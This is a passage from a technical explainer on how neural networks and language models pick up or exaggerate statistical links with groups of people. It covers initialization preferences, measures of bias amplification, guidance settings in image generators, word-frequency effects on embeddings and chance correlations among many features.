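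A component called ReLU is one cause. It replaces negative numbers inside the network with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the network's internal values are positive on average for every picture. This shifts all pictures in the same direction from the origin, the point where every internal value is zero. The boundary between "cat" and "dog" passes near the origin, so most pictures can end up on one side of the boundary. Adding layers strengthens the effect. Alternatives to ReLU that keep the values centred on zero largely avoid it.

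Training has to remove this preference before the network can become accurate. Francazi and colleagues give an upper limit for balanced data:

accuracy ≤ 1 − (share of guesses for the favourite class − 1/number of classes)

If a network assigns 90% of pictures to one of two equally common classes, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − (0.9 − 0.5) = 60%. In experiments, networks with a stronger initial preference took longer to lose it. The preference also appears when engineers replace only the last layer of a trained network with random weights, a common way to adapt a network to a new task.

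A later paper, *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025), found that the early effects can resemble those of unbalanced data. Early in training, networks with a strong initial preference were much more accurate on the preferred class than on the other, although the two classes were equally common. Many networks include a normalization step, which rescales their internal values. Placing this step after the ReLU component led to a neutral start, while placing it before often preserved or strengthened the preference. Engineers who choose a design from short trial runs could therefore pick one that does well on only some classes.

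The choice of loss also matters. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) examines two losses that give less weight to examples whose labels look wrong. If an untrained network has a strong preference, correct labels can look wrong too, and these losses may then fail to correct that preference.

Untrained language models also favour some predictions over others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 random sequences to untrained networks of the kind behind current language models and recorded which token (a word or part of a word) each network ranked as most likely to come next. By chance, each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would come first about 0.002% of the time. In a network with 1.2 billion weights, one token came first in 10.2% of the longest sequences.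 A different set of random weights produced a different top token. The effect was much weaker in a small network based on another design, where no token came first more than 0.09% of the time.

Li and colleagues found traces of these preferences even after extensive training, enough to tell apart two models that differed only in their random starting weights. These traces may still have no noticeable effect on what a model writes.

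A network can favour one answer without linking a group to a trait. If it labels everyone "undesirable", it treats both groups alike, so its predictions have zero contingency. But this preference sets the starting point for training, and predictions for the larger group can move away from it faster. Suppose the logistic model starts by predicting 90% good behaviour for both groups, well above the true 69.2%. After one step it predicts 88.7% for the majority and 89.4% for the minority, so the minority now looks slightly better.

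Random starting weights could therefore give one network a temporary bias against a minority and another a temporary bias in its favour. Over many separately trained networks, these biases should roughly cancel out. If most networks end up with the same stereotype, random starting weights are unlikely to be the reason.

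## When does a model exaggerate a link that is in its data?

Suppose 60% of the cooking pictures in a training set show women, and a classifier must decide whether the cook in a new picture is a woman or a man. If nothing else in the picture indicates which, the correct probability for "woman" is 60%. A classifier that picks its answers at random with this probability will match the proportion in the training data, but one that always outputs the most likely label will output "woman" every time.

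A model judged only on accuracy scores higher by exaggerating the link. Always answering "woman" is correct for 60% of the pictures, while answering "woman" at random 60% of the time is correct for only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Training need not have distorted anything, because the model's probability is exactly right and the exaggeration arises only when a rule turns that probability into a label.

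Such a rule would have hidden the small gap between the groups in the logistic model, but it can also widen a gap. Suppose women appear in 60% of cooking pictures and 40% of repair pictures. If the rule gives every picture the gender more common for its activity, it labels all the cooking pictures "woman" and all the repair pictures "man", and the difference grows from 20 percentage points to 100. If women appear in the same share of both kinds of picture, neither the data nor the labels link gender to activity.

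Most pictures do contain some evidence about the cook. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how often the best possible classifier then outputs the more common label. They assume that the evidence follows a bell curve for each label, with the same spread, and that the averages of the two curves lie D spreads apart. For the cooking pictures, the share labelled "woman" is

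1 − 0.4 × Φ(β + D/2) − 0.6 × Φ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(0.6/0.4)/D

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula gives these results:

| Strength of the evidence (D) | Labelled "woman" | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 63% |
| 1 | 68% | 71% |
| 2 | 62% | 85% |

The classifier relies more on the base rate as the evidence gets weaker. Leino and colleagues call this kind of exaggeration unavoidable, because any correction would make the classifier less accurate. They also found it in real data. In one dataset on drug use, the common outcome made up 78% of cases, and a simple classifier predicted it about 90% of the time.

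### Measuring the exaggeration

Research on bias amplification in image recognition grew rapidly after Zhao, Wang and colleagues published *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). They trained a model to name the activity in a picture and the people or things taking part. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures but only 16% of the cooks in the model's output for new pictures.

For each of 212 activities, Zhao and colleagues identified the more common gender in the training pictures and measured how much its share rose in the model's predictions. The average rise was 5.0 percentage points. It was 3.6 points in a second collection, COCO, where the model had to recognize 66 kinds of object. The rise was larger (7.2 and 8.1 points) where one gender already had a share of over 70%. However, the share rose in fewer than half of the activities. The model also scored only about 24% on the activity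 task, so it had many opportunities to fall back on base rates.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure. Like the score that Hellström and colleagues describe, it ignores how common each group is overall. In COCO, men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so the 2017 measure counts ovens as linked with men. But men's overall share is 71%, so ovens are actually linked with women. When the model exaggerated that link, the measure showed a decrease in bias.

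It also cannot show whether the model's error is in predicting gender or in predicting objects. Men's share of the pictures with a keyboard rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model labelled too many of the people near keyboards as men. The rise alone could also suggest that the model predicted too many keyboards in pictures of men, when it actually predicted too few.

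Wang and Russakovsky's replacement gives a separate score for each direction. To test whether a person's group influences the predicted label, it starts from this difference:

P(predicted label | group) − P(true label | group)

The difference keeps its sign if group and label occur together more often than their base rates would suggest, and is reversed otherwise. The score is the average over all combinations of group and label. Suppose that 30 of the 90 people in one group have a label, as do 20 of the 30 people in another. A model that gives the label to nobody in the larger group and everybody in the smaller one has exaggerated the link as far as possible. The 2017 measure gives −0.6, because the larger group's share of the people with the label falls from 60% to zero, while the new measure gives +0.33.

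Some of the original finding was an artefact of the cutoff. On Zhao and colleagues' COCO test pictures, the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, but only 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cutoff so that the model predicted the right overall share of men, the amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate remedy, which adjusts the labels of all the pictures together to keep each object's gender ratio near that in the training data, had reduced it only to 0.021.

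Wang and Russakovsky showed the reliance on base rates more directly by hiding the people in pictures. They trained a network to recognize objects and gender, then repeated the training with the people partly or fully masked. The score for inferring gender from objects rose from 0.027 to 0.043 with partial masks and 0.049 with full ones. With less of the person visible, the network relied more on the objects. The influence of gender on the predicted objects stayed close to zero.

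A model that perfectly reproduces unfair labels has zero amplification, so zero amplification doesn't show that a model is fair. Amplification scores can also differ between equally accurate training runs, so a single run is weak evidence.

### Is the group easier to recognize than the label?

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran the most systematic experiments, in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They randomly divided the classes in standard image collections into "positive" and "negative" ones, then created two groups by inverting some of the images. A network can easily detect inversion, which has no natural connection with what an image shows, so they could set the strength of the link exactly. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. As a result, 80% of the normal images and 20% of the inverted ones were positive, a contingency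 of 60 percentage points.

Amplification is not inevitable in this version, because errors unrelated to the group weaken the link. A classifier that used only inversion would be right 80% of the time, but its errors would follow the group and raise the contingency to 100 points. A classifier that ignored inversion and recognized the object correctly in 80% of the images in each group would be just as accurate. But it would label 68% of normal images and 32% of inverted ones positive, so the contingency would fall to 36 points.

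Whether a network exaggerates or weakens a link seems to depend on whether it can recognize the group or the class more easily. To test this, Hall and colleagues overlaid two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. When the group photograph was faint, the networks weakened the link. As it became more visible than the class photograph, they began to exaggerate the link, and did so increasingly.

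The same thing happened during training. In the experiment with inverted images, amplification was strongest early on, when the network had become accurate on images with their group's usual label but was very inaccurate on the rest. Amplification declined as the network learned to recognize the objects, though it rose slightly each time the researchers lowered the learning rate. When they swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the object determined the group, the network weakened the link early in training instead of amplifying it.

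Amplification was high in small networks, fell as networks grew, and rose again in the largest. Varying the penalty on large weights gave a similar curve. Hall and colleagues suspect that small networks can learn little beyond the easy group feature, while large ones learn more but also use the group to become more confident. Overconfidence, the tendency to give predictions more probability than their accuracy warrants, cannot be the whole explanation. Among the larger networks, amplification rose with overconfidence, but among the smaller ones it fell as overconfidence increased.

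More training data generally reduced amplification, but amplification was also low with very little data, perhaps because the networks memorized examples without learning the link. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to amplification because it rose steadily with the amount of data, while amplification first rose and then fell. The weight penalty that gave the best accuracy was also weaker than the one that gave the least amplification.

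Hall and colleagues found no amplification when inversion and label were unrelated, but their measure could hardly have detected any. It defines the direction of amplification by the link already in the data. When there is no link, the differences for the two labels cancel, so the measure would miss a link that training had created.

Their results come from small images with two labels and artificial groups. Leino and colleagues describe a more natural case, which Stock and Cissé reported in 2017. In a large photo collection, about equal numbers of basketball pictures showed black people and white people. Of the pictures a network labelled "basketball", 78% showed black people and 44% showed white people. Skin colour was still a useful clue to basketball in these data if black people were rarer in the other categories.

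### Many weak clues

A better classifier would avoid some exaggeration. Leino and colleagues trace one form of this avoidable exaggeration to weak features, each of which gives very little information about the label. They use "bias amplification" to mean predicting a label more often than it occurs, whether or not the label is related to a group.

In the main simulation, the two labels are equally common. Each label has one strong feature in its favour, but all the weak features favour the same label. The best possible classifier would give each weak feature a small weight and predict both labels equally often. When training data are scarce, gradient descent gives the weak features too much weight. The error on each feature is slight, but the errors add up across hundreds of features that favour the same label. With 1,000 weak features, the trained classifier predicted the favoured label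 about 74% of the time. This excess over 50% shrinks as the training data grow.

The remedy is to remove weak features. Leino and colleagues tried this on a network that predicted whether people in photographs were labeled "attractive", as about half of them were. Removing the features with the least influence cut the excess from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2, and accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. Their theory may not explain why this worked, because the features inside the network were split almost evenly between the two labels, with no large surplus on one side. On a colon cancer dataset, the same remedy reduced the excess only from 23.1 points to 22.6.

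This mechanism could also exaggerate links between a label and a group of people. A photograph may reveal a person's gender through many small details of hair, clothing and background. If each detail is weakly related to the label in the training data, a network that overweights all of them will rely too much on gender. The experiments did not test this directly.

### Groups of equal size

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, define the term differently again, as a growing gap in error between groups. They compare one model trained on everybody with separate models trained on each group:

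- Expected disparity (EDD) is the difference between the two groups' test errors when each group has its own model.
- Observed disparity (ODD) is the same difference when both groups share a model.
- Amplification (ADD) is ODD divided by EDD, and a value above 1 means that sharing a model has widened the gap.

Suppose the separate models have errors of 20% and 22%, and the shared model has errors of 10% and 16%. The gap grows from two points to six, so amplification is 3, even though both groups are better off. This ratio measures inequality between groups, so one has to look at the errors themselves to see whether either group is worse off.

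Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for these quantities in ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. They pass the features through a layer of random weights to imitate neural networks of different sizes. The formulas show that amplification can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious features. In their simulations of this case, the groups differ in how the features determine the label, so one shared model has to fit two rules. The groups can also differ in how much their features vary and in how noisy their labels are.

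The effect of model size depends on the number of features. If there are more features than training examples, amplification peaks when the model has about as many weights as examples, and it stays above 1 in larger models. If the numbers of features and examples are nearly equal, amplification rises with model size and levels off far above 1.

A strong penalty or a short training time keeps the ratio near 1. With longer training, the ratio tends to rise in models with more weights than examples and fall in models with fewer. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, amplification was highest early in training. The two findings are compatible because a network can exaggerate the link between group and label early in training while its gap in error is no larger than separate models would produce.

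Sharing a model can also reduce inequality. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones in the training set. Networks trained separately on each colour differed widely in performance. A single network trained on both had a much smaller gap, because what it learned from the cleaner red examples also applied to the green ones. This fits the theory, but only because the two colours followed the same rule.

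### Why the majority comes first

The order of learning also matters when one group is much larger. In the logistic model trained on the 1976 table, the prediction for the majority improved faster because more statements contributed to each step. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to deep networks by writing the training loss as the sum of one part from the majority's examples and one from the minority's.

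They prove that if the minority's share is small enough, every solution that training on all the data could settle on is close to a "stereotypical predictor", a solution that training on the majority alone could settle on. Almost everywhere, any small step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss. The exceptions are all near stereotypical predictors, where the slope is so slight that gradient descent moves very slowly.

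An example with a single weight x shows the timing. The majority's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, and the minority's is 0.01 × (x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = 1. The total loss is lowest at x = 0.0099. Starting from x = −2 with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0 and about 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance to 0.0099. Even then, x is far from 1. Longer training helps a minority only if the model is flexible enough to fit both groups.

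Real networks often are. Bachoc and colleagues measured how much longer these networks had to train to reach 90% accuracy on the minority than to reach 90% overall. An extra 450% means that if a network took 10 passes through the data to reach 90% overall, it took 55 to reach 90% on the minority.

| Task | Minority | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Object photographs, small network (0.5 million weights) | One class, cut from 5,000 images to 50 | 450% |
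| Object photographs, large network (42 million weights) | The same | 145% |
| Income records | High-earning women, 3% of the data | 416% |
| Satellite images | Bluish images, 3% of the data | 45% |

The delay disappeared when the researchers kept 80% of the class's images instead of 1%. In another experiment, with a minority of about 3%, they trained a network on the majority alone and then continued training it on all the data. The network needed 469 more passes to settle, although its weights ended only 0.6% away from where they had started.

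Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks. The delays are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the study mostly measured accuracy on the training examples. A large network can memorize 50 images without learning to recognize new ones. In the object photographs, the minority was also a class, so those results concern rare labels, not a group of people whose labels vary.

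### Image generators

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion makes each picture from random noise instead of picking the most likely label, so it could in principle reproduce the proportions in its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why it seemed not to. They generated pictures for 62 occupations and found that the gender imbalance was, on average, 12.6 percentage points larger than in training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupations.

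Most of this amplification came from comparing pictures generated from prompts that did not mention gender with training pictures, many of whose captions did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions gave it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, but they also made up 10% of the training pictures of engineers whose captions did not mention gender. A survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), still gives the engineers as an example of amplification.

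When Seshadri and colleagues left out captions that mentioned gender, the average amplification fell to 8.7 points. When they also chose the captions most similar to the prompts, it fell to 4.4 points. The remaining 4.4 points could be real amplification or the result of further differences between captions and prompts.

Changing a generator's settings can produce real amplification even when its weights stay the same. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained generators on data with links of known strength, such as images in which each digit usually had a particular background colour. The same trained generator weakened the link under some settings and strengthened it under others.

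One of these settings is guidance, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely. At each step, the generator works out how it would change the picture with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference. Roughly speaking, guidance of strength w changes the probability of showing a woman to something proportional to

P(woman | prompt)^(1 + w) / P(woman)^w

and likewise for a man. Suppose that women appear in 60% of cooking pictures and half of all pictures. The formula gives 69% women at w = 1 and 84% at w = 3, so guidance moves the generator toward the likeliest label. If women appeared in 60% of all pictures, their share would stay at 60%, because cooking would then have no link with gender to exaggerate.

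The number of steps also affects the strength of the link. When Roos and colleagues generated portraits of a lawyer with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share showing men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. They did not estimate the share in the training data, so this result doesn't show whether the generator exaggerates the link. Picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, so using fewer steps could reduce the imbalance with little loss of quality.

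### Language models

Language models have a comparable setting called temperature. Lowering it makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, a 60% to 40% split between two words becomes 69% to 31%.

Whether a language model counts as amplifying a link depends on what its output is compared with. Wang and Russakovsky had a model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. The same answers gave an amplification score of 0.137 compared with equal use of "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, and −0.125 compared with US employment statistics. Only the Wikipedia comparison is evidence of whether the model exaggerated a link in its training data, and Wikipedia was only part of that data.

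OLMo is a family of language models with public training data, so researchers can compare the models' associations with those in the data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Thaler and colleagues, which found that an early OLMo model exaggerated the links between gender and occupation in its pretraining text. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions partly reduced the disparities but left the stereotypes in place.

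Gadhia and colleagues asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying a gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers as after pretraining alone, and rose to 2.8 and then 3.1 times as high after two further stages of training. If half the workers had been women after pretraining, about 76% would have been women after the final stage.

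The fine-tuning examples do not explain this, since they contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mention most of the 15 occupations mainly in connection with men. Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the pretrained version was given a text to continue while the others were given an instruction. This difference cannot explain the later increases, and Gadhia and colleagues did not analyse the data from those stages.

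The share of women rose across occupations, but the differences between occupations persisted, so this shift is also different from exaggerating a link. A model can move away from its data's base rate for gender and still associate some jobs with women and others with men.

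## Does being mentioned rarely change what a model associates with a group?

Text mentions some groups far more often than others. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often each of 3,757 American first names appeared in reconstructions of the training text of four early language models. In the reconstruction for GPT-2, the median name for white men occurred 13,593 times and the median name for Hispanic women 679 times. If rarity by itself changed a name's associations, a model could become biased against a group even if its training text described all groups alike.

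### How a word gets its vector

Language models represent each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Older methods such as skip-gram and GloVe produce only these vectors, one per word, so they are easier to study.

Skip-gram starts with random vectors and moves through the text one word at a time. It adjusts each word's vector to fit better with the word's neighbours, for example the ten words on either side, and worse with a few words picked at random. "Nurse" and "doctor" have similar neighbours, so the adjustments push their vectors in similar directions. GloVe counts how often each pair of words occurs close together, then fits vectors to the logarithms of these counts. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

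A rare word's vector gets few adjustments, and each depends on a single sentence. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the vector of a token that occurs once receives at most a hundred-thousandth of the training signal of a token that occurs a million times. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) found that in Pythia-410m, a small language model, rare tokens' vectors varied more during training than those of frequent tokens.

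### Shuffling Wikipedia

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested a common way of measuring a word's gender bias:

bias = average similarity to eight female words − average similarity to eight male words

The female words include "she", "her" and "daughter", and the male words include "he", "his" and "son". When Valentini and colleagues trained vectors on English Wikipedia, frequent words tended to score as male with both skip-gram and GloVe. With GloVe, rare words tended to score as female.

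Wikipedia might use common words more in connection with men. To test this, the researchers shuffled its roughly 1.7 billion words into five random orders, trained new vectors on each version, and averaged each word's five scores. Shuffling destroys real associations but leaves every word's frequency unchanged. "He" still occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, so most words have more male neighbours than female ones, but only in proportion to these totals. Apart from chance, the shuffled text has zero contingency between gender and any other word.

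The bias scores still depended on frequency:

| | Rare words | Frequent words |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Slightly male | Male, large effect |
| GloVe | Female | Male, large effect |
| Counts only | Slightly male | Slightly male |

The effects were large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times, which make up about 11,800 of the 222,000 words tested. The effect size is the average score divided by the spread of the scores, so a large effect means that frequent words leaned the same way consistently, but the lean could still be small.

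The measure in the last row uses no vectors. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a word's rate near female words to its rate near male words. Suppose a word occurs 840 times near the eight female words and 2,480 times near the eight male ones. The female words occur 8.4 million times in Wikipedia and the male words 24.8 million times, so both rates are one in 10,000 and the score is zero. This measure showed no clear dependence on frequency.

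### Are the vectors or the metric at fault?

A companion study by Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, examined the vectors without reference to gender. After shuffling, any two words should be about equally similar on average, but pairs of frequent words were more similar than other pairs. Similarity still depended on frequency when the researchers replaced the cosine with straight-line distance, and in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried. The two directions in which the vectors varied most were closely related to word frequency.

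The vectors therefore encode frequency. With skip-gram, this probably happens because text and training are limited. With unlimited amounts of both, every word in a shuffled text would have the same mix of neighbours and get the same vector. With GloVe, a frequent word has higher counts with all its neighbours, and training fits the vectors to those counts. GloVe also gives each word a separate number that could account for its frequency, like the intercept in the logistic model, but training can still store some of the frequency in the vectors.

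It is reasonable for a model to encode word frequency, which is a real property of the text and helps predict words. The error arises when the resulting vectors are compared using a metric that counts similar frequency as similar meaning. Because "he" is more common than "she", other common words then seem male. A search engine or classifier that relies on similarity between vectors could have the same problem.

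The distortion can be large in ordinary text too. Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" from the unshuffled Wikipedia until about 10,000 uses of the word were left, while "she" stayed almost as common as before. Because the deletions were random, the remaining sentences described men the same way on average. Yet with GloVe, "war" and "battle" then scored as more female than "hostess". With skip-gram, only very frequent words changed much. They got similar results with "African" and "European", or "rich" and "poor", instead of the pronouns. A group's measured associations can change just because the text mentions it less, so filters that make a group rarer may have this side effect.

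### Rare names and unpleasant words

Positive words are more common than negative ones in most text. If words of similar frequency have similar vectors, common names will tend to be close to positive words and rare names to negative ones. This is the same pairing as in a pseudocontingency.

*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) found signs that a model's associations with a group depend on how often the group is mentioned. The study used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and measured, for each area, how much closer Black names were to unpleasant words than white names were. These scores correlated with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation, but not always in the expected direction. Areas with higher scores had more implicit bias (correlation 0.23) but less racial resentment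 (−0.19).

When the researchers controlled for how common Black names were in each area's tweets, none of the five correlations remained statistically significant. The correlation with implicit bias fell to 0.06. The data don't fully support their conclusion that the measured bias was entirely an artefact. The correlation with segregation was −0.12 with this control, the same as with ordinary controls such as poverty and population, where it had counted as significant. The study also compared areas with one another, so it doesn't show that the average link between Black names and unpleasant words is an artefact.

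Wolfe and Caliskan studied BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, which compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. In BERT, rarer minority names were less associated with pleasantness, but only with one of two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49 with that list and −0.02 with the other. No other model had a correlation above 0.23 with either list. BERT showed the opposite pattern for gender. The more common a woman's name was, the more strongly BERT associated it with family rather than career. Frequent mention can evidently strengthen a stereotype, perhaps because the training text contains it.

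Wolfe and Caliskan also put every name into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit. In all four models, the vectors of rarer names changed less from sentence to sentence. The researchers took this result, and a measure of how much each model transformed a name's initial vector, as evidence that models overfit rare names to the few contexts they have seen. However, *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported a bug in the code for the second measure. After the correction, that measure no longer correlated significantly with a name's frequency. The remaining result, that rarer names' vectors changed less, could equally mean that the models had learned too little about those names.

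### What newer models show

Word frequency still matters in more recent language models. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that it influenced word vectors throughout training. Some models also store part of the frequency information outside these vectors. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that removing certain numbers from a model's last stage made rare words more probable. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) found that in one language model with an unusual design, a vector's length was unrelated to frequency, though its direction could still be related to it.

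In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) directly compared how often facts appear in a model's training text with how the model represents them internally. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred together. Then they tested whether one simple formula could approximate the model's computation for all facts of the same kind, such as countries and their capitals.

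The formula worked better the more often the pairs had occurred together (r = 0.82). It worked almost perfectly once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for a larger OLMo model, or about 4,000 times for a smaller one, no matter how early in training this happened. The researchers also used how well the formula fitted to estimate how often a term had occurred in the training text, and about 70% of these estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual count.

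Models can also know rare facts without representing them so simply. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average, but the larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time when its prompt included a few examples. Merullo and colleagues studied only facts, and stereotypes may behave differently. If stereotypes behave the same way, a model would represent the supposed traits of a rarely mentioned group less simply, whether those traits are flattering or not.

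Research on names offers some support for this. Most models have a single token for "Emily" but may build "Emilee" from two tokens. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined 12 tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Among the more common names, 47% of those associated with white people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 18% of those associated with Black people. The gap remained after they controlled for the names' length and frequency among Florida voters.

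Nayeem and Rafiei then paired single-token names with names split into several tokens, matching them for race, gender and similar frequency, and looked at the adjectives that three models linked with each name partway through their computation. When the prompt was about a fellowship applicant, split names had weaker links to words like "excellent". When it was about a patient, they had weaker links to "worried" and "ill". This looks like shrinkage, which weakens good and bad impressions alike, rather than a general hostility to rare names. However, Nayeem and Rafiei did not know how often the names had occurred in the models' training text, and by the end of the computation the gap had reversed for patients and for job applicants.

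Some models seem to favour frequent words in general, even as answers to questions that ask for something bad. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can fine-tune a language model to give better ones. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the best thing ever is. More frequent words received higher scores in all ten models when the question was about the best thing ever, and in seven when it was about the worst. After controlling for how positive or negative each word is, the effect appeared in two models for the best thing and eight for the worst.

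Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small models which of two names fitted a sentence better. These models also leaned towards popular names, although the order of the two names affected their choices much more. Many of the sentences were about ordinary events such as birthdays and taxes, so this too is weak evidence of a link between common names and good traits.

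Frequency does not explain every association that models share. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models tend to associate abstract words with men and concrete words with women. This pattern remained in 10 of 12 models after controlling for word frequency, and it appeared in 11 models among the rarest fifth of words.

### Could rarity give many models the same stereotype?

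Estimates are noisier for rarer words. In a shuffled Wikipedia, the eight female words would appear a total of about ten times near a word that occurs 100 times, and chance would typically change this count by about three, or 30%. For a word that occurs 100,000 times, the typical error would be about 1%. Random starting weights also add noise, but this noise should average out over many training runs.

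Rarity also makes a model more dependent on the few contexts in which a name appears. Suppose five mentions of a name come from reports of one crime. They make up 25% of the mentions if the name occurs 20 times, but only 0.025% if it occurs 20,000 times. Any model trained on this text could learn to link the name with crime, whatever its starting weights, so models from different companies that use the same web pages could share a stereotype about a particular group. But one rare name might become linked with crime and another with chess, so this wouldn't create a bias against rare groups in general unless the text described them more negatively, in which case the bias would already be in the data.

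A systematic shift is different because it could bias many models against rare groups even if the text had zero contingency. The shuffling experiments show such a shift in word vectors. Each shuffle created different chance associations, but Valentini and colleagues got the same overall pattern every time. Shrinkage is also systematic. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that the usual penalty on large weights affects rare tokens most, and that the effect doesn't show in the overall training loss. But the direction of the shift would depend on whether the text mostly praised or mostly criticized the groups, as it did for small groups in the earlier examples.

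Evidence that such a shift creates stereotypes in large language models is much weaker. A low score for a group can also have other causes. The reward models that Christian and colleagues tested ranked "Black people" about 6,600th on average out of some 7,500 things, people and concepts, while human volunteers ranked it about 200th. The researchers suspect that training to avoid harmful answers taught the models to avoid mentioning such groups.

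Experiments with a single copy of each model cannot settle this question, because even broad findings can change when researchers retrain a model with different random choices, as Biderman and colleagues point out. Nobody seems to have trained several large language models on zero-contingency text to see whether they all disfavour the same rare groups.

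## Why do models rely on accidental features?

Shuffling Wikipedia removes every real association between words, but each shuffled copy still contains some associations by chance. Almost any fair sample from a population in which two things are unrelated will also show some association between them. For one group and one trait, this association is usually weak, but a neural network can use thousands of features, and a few of them will fit the labels surprisingly well by chance.

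### How strong can a chance link be?

Suppose a training set has n examples, each with a label and m features that are unrelated to the label in the population. In the sample, the correlation between the label and any one feature varies around zero, with a typical size of 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 examples.

The largest of many such correlations is much bigger. On a bell curve, the chance of a value more than t typical spreads from the centre falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). About one of the m features should get that far when m × e^(−t²/2) = 1, so t is about √(2 ln m), and

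largest correlation ≈ √(2 ln(m) / n)

For 100 examples and 10,000 features, the formula gives √(2 × 9.21 / 100) = 0.43, a slight overestimate because there are so few examples. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of a single chance correlation between normally distributed variables. Under that distribution, the largest of 10,000 chance correlations is typically about 0.39.

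| Examples | 100 features | 10,000 features | 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Four times as much data halves the largest chance correlation, while squaring the number of features raises it by only 41%.

A model can also combine features. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulated datasets with 60 examples and up to 6,400 unrelated variables, and found that the best combination of four could correlate very highly with another unrelated variable. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) worked out how fast this correlation grows as more features are combined. Their result implies that four independent features can together reach nearly twice the correlation of the best single one, as long as the combined correlation stays well below 1.

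A study of gene activity in 90 people illustrates the danger of relying on accidental features. A standard method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements, which together predicted the activity of another gene with a correlation of 0.92. To judge whether this is impressive, we have to compare it with the best fit that 25 measurements picked from 47,292 unrelated to that gene would give, not with zero.

These figures describe the feature with the strongest chance correlation, which nobody can identify in advance. For a group and a trait chosen beforehand, the typical chance correlation is only 1/√n, or 0.001 with a million examples. But if the group is small, a tiny correlation can correspond to a larger difference in how common the trait is. In a sample of 10,000 people that includes 100 from a minority, the typical chance correlation with a trait that half of all people have is 0.01. That corresponds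 to a difference of five percentage points between the minority and everyone else.

### Which feature does a network learn first?

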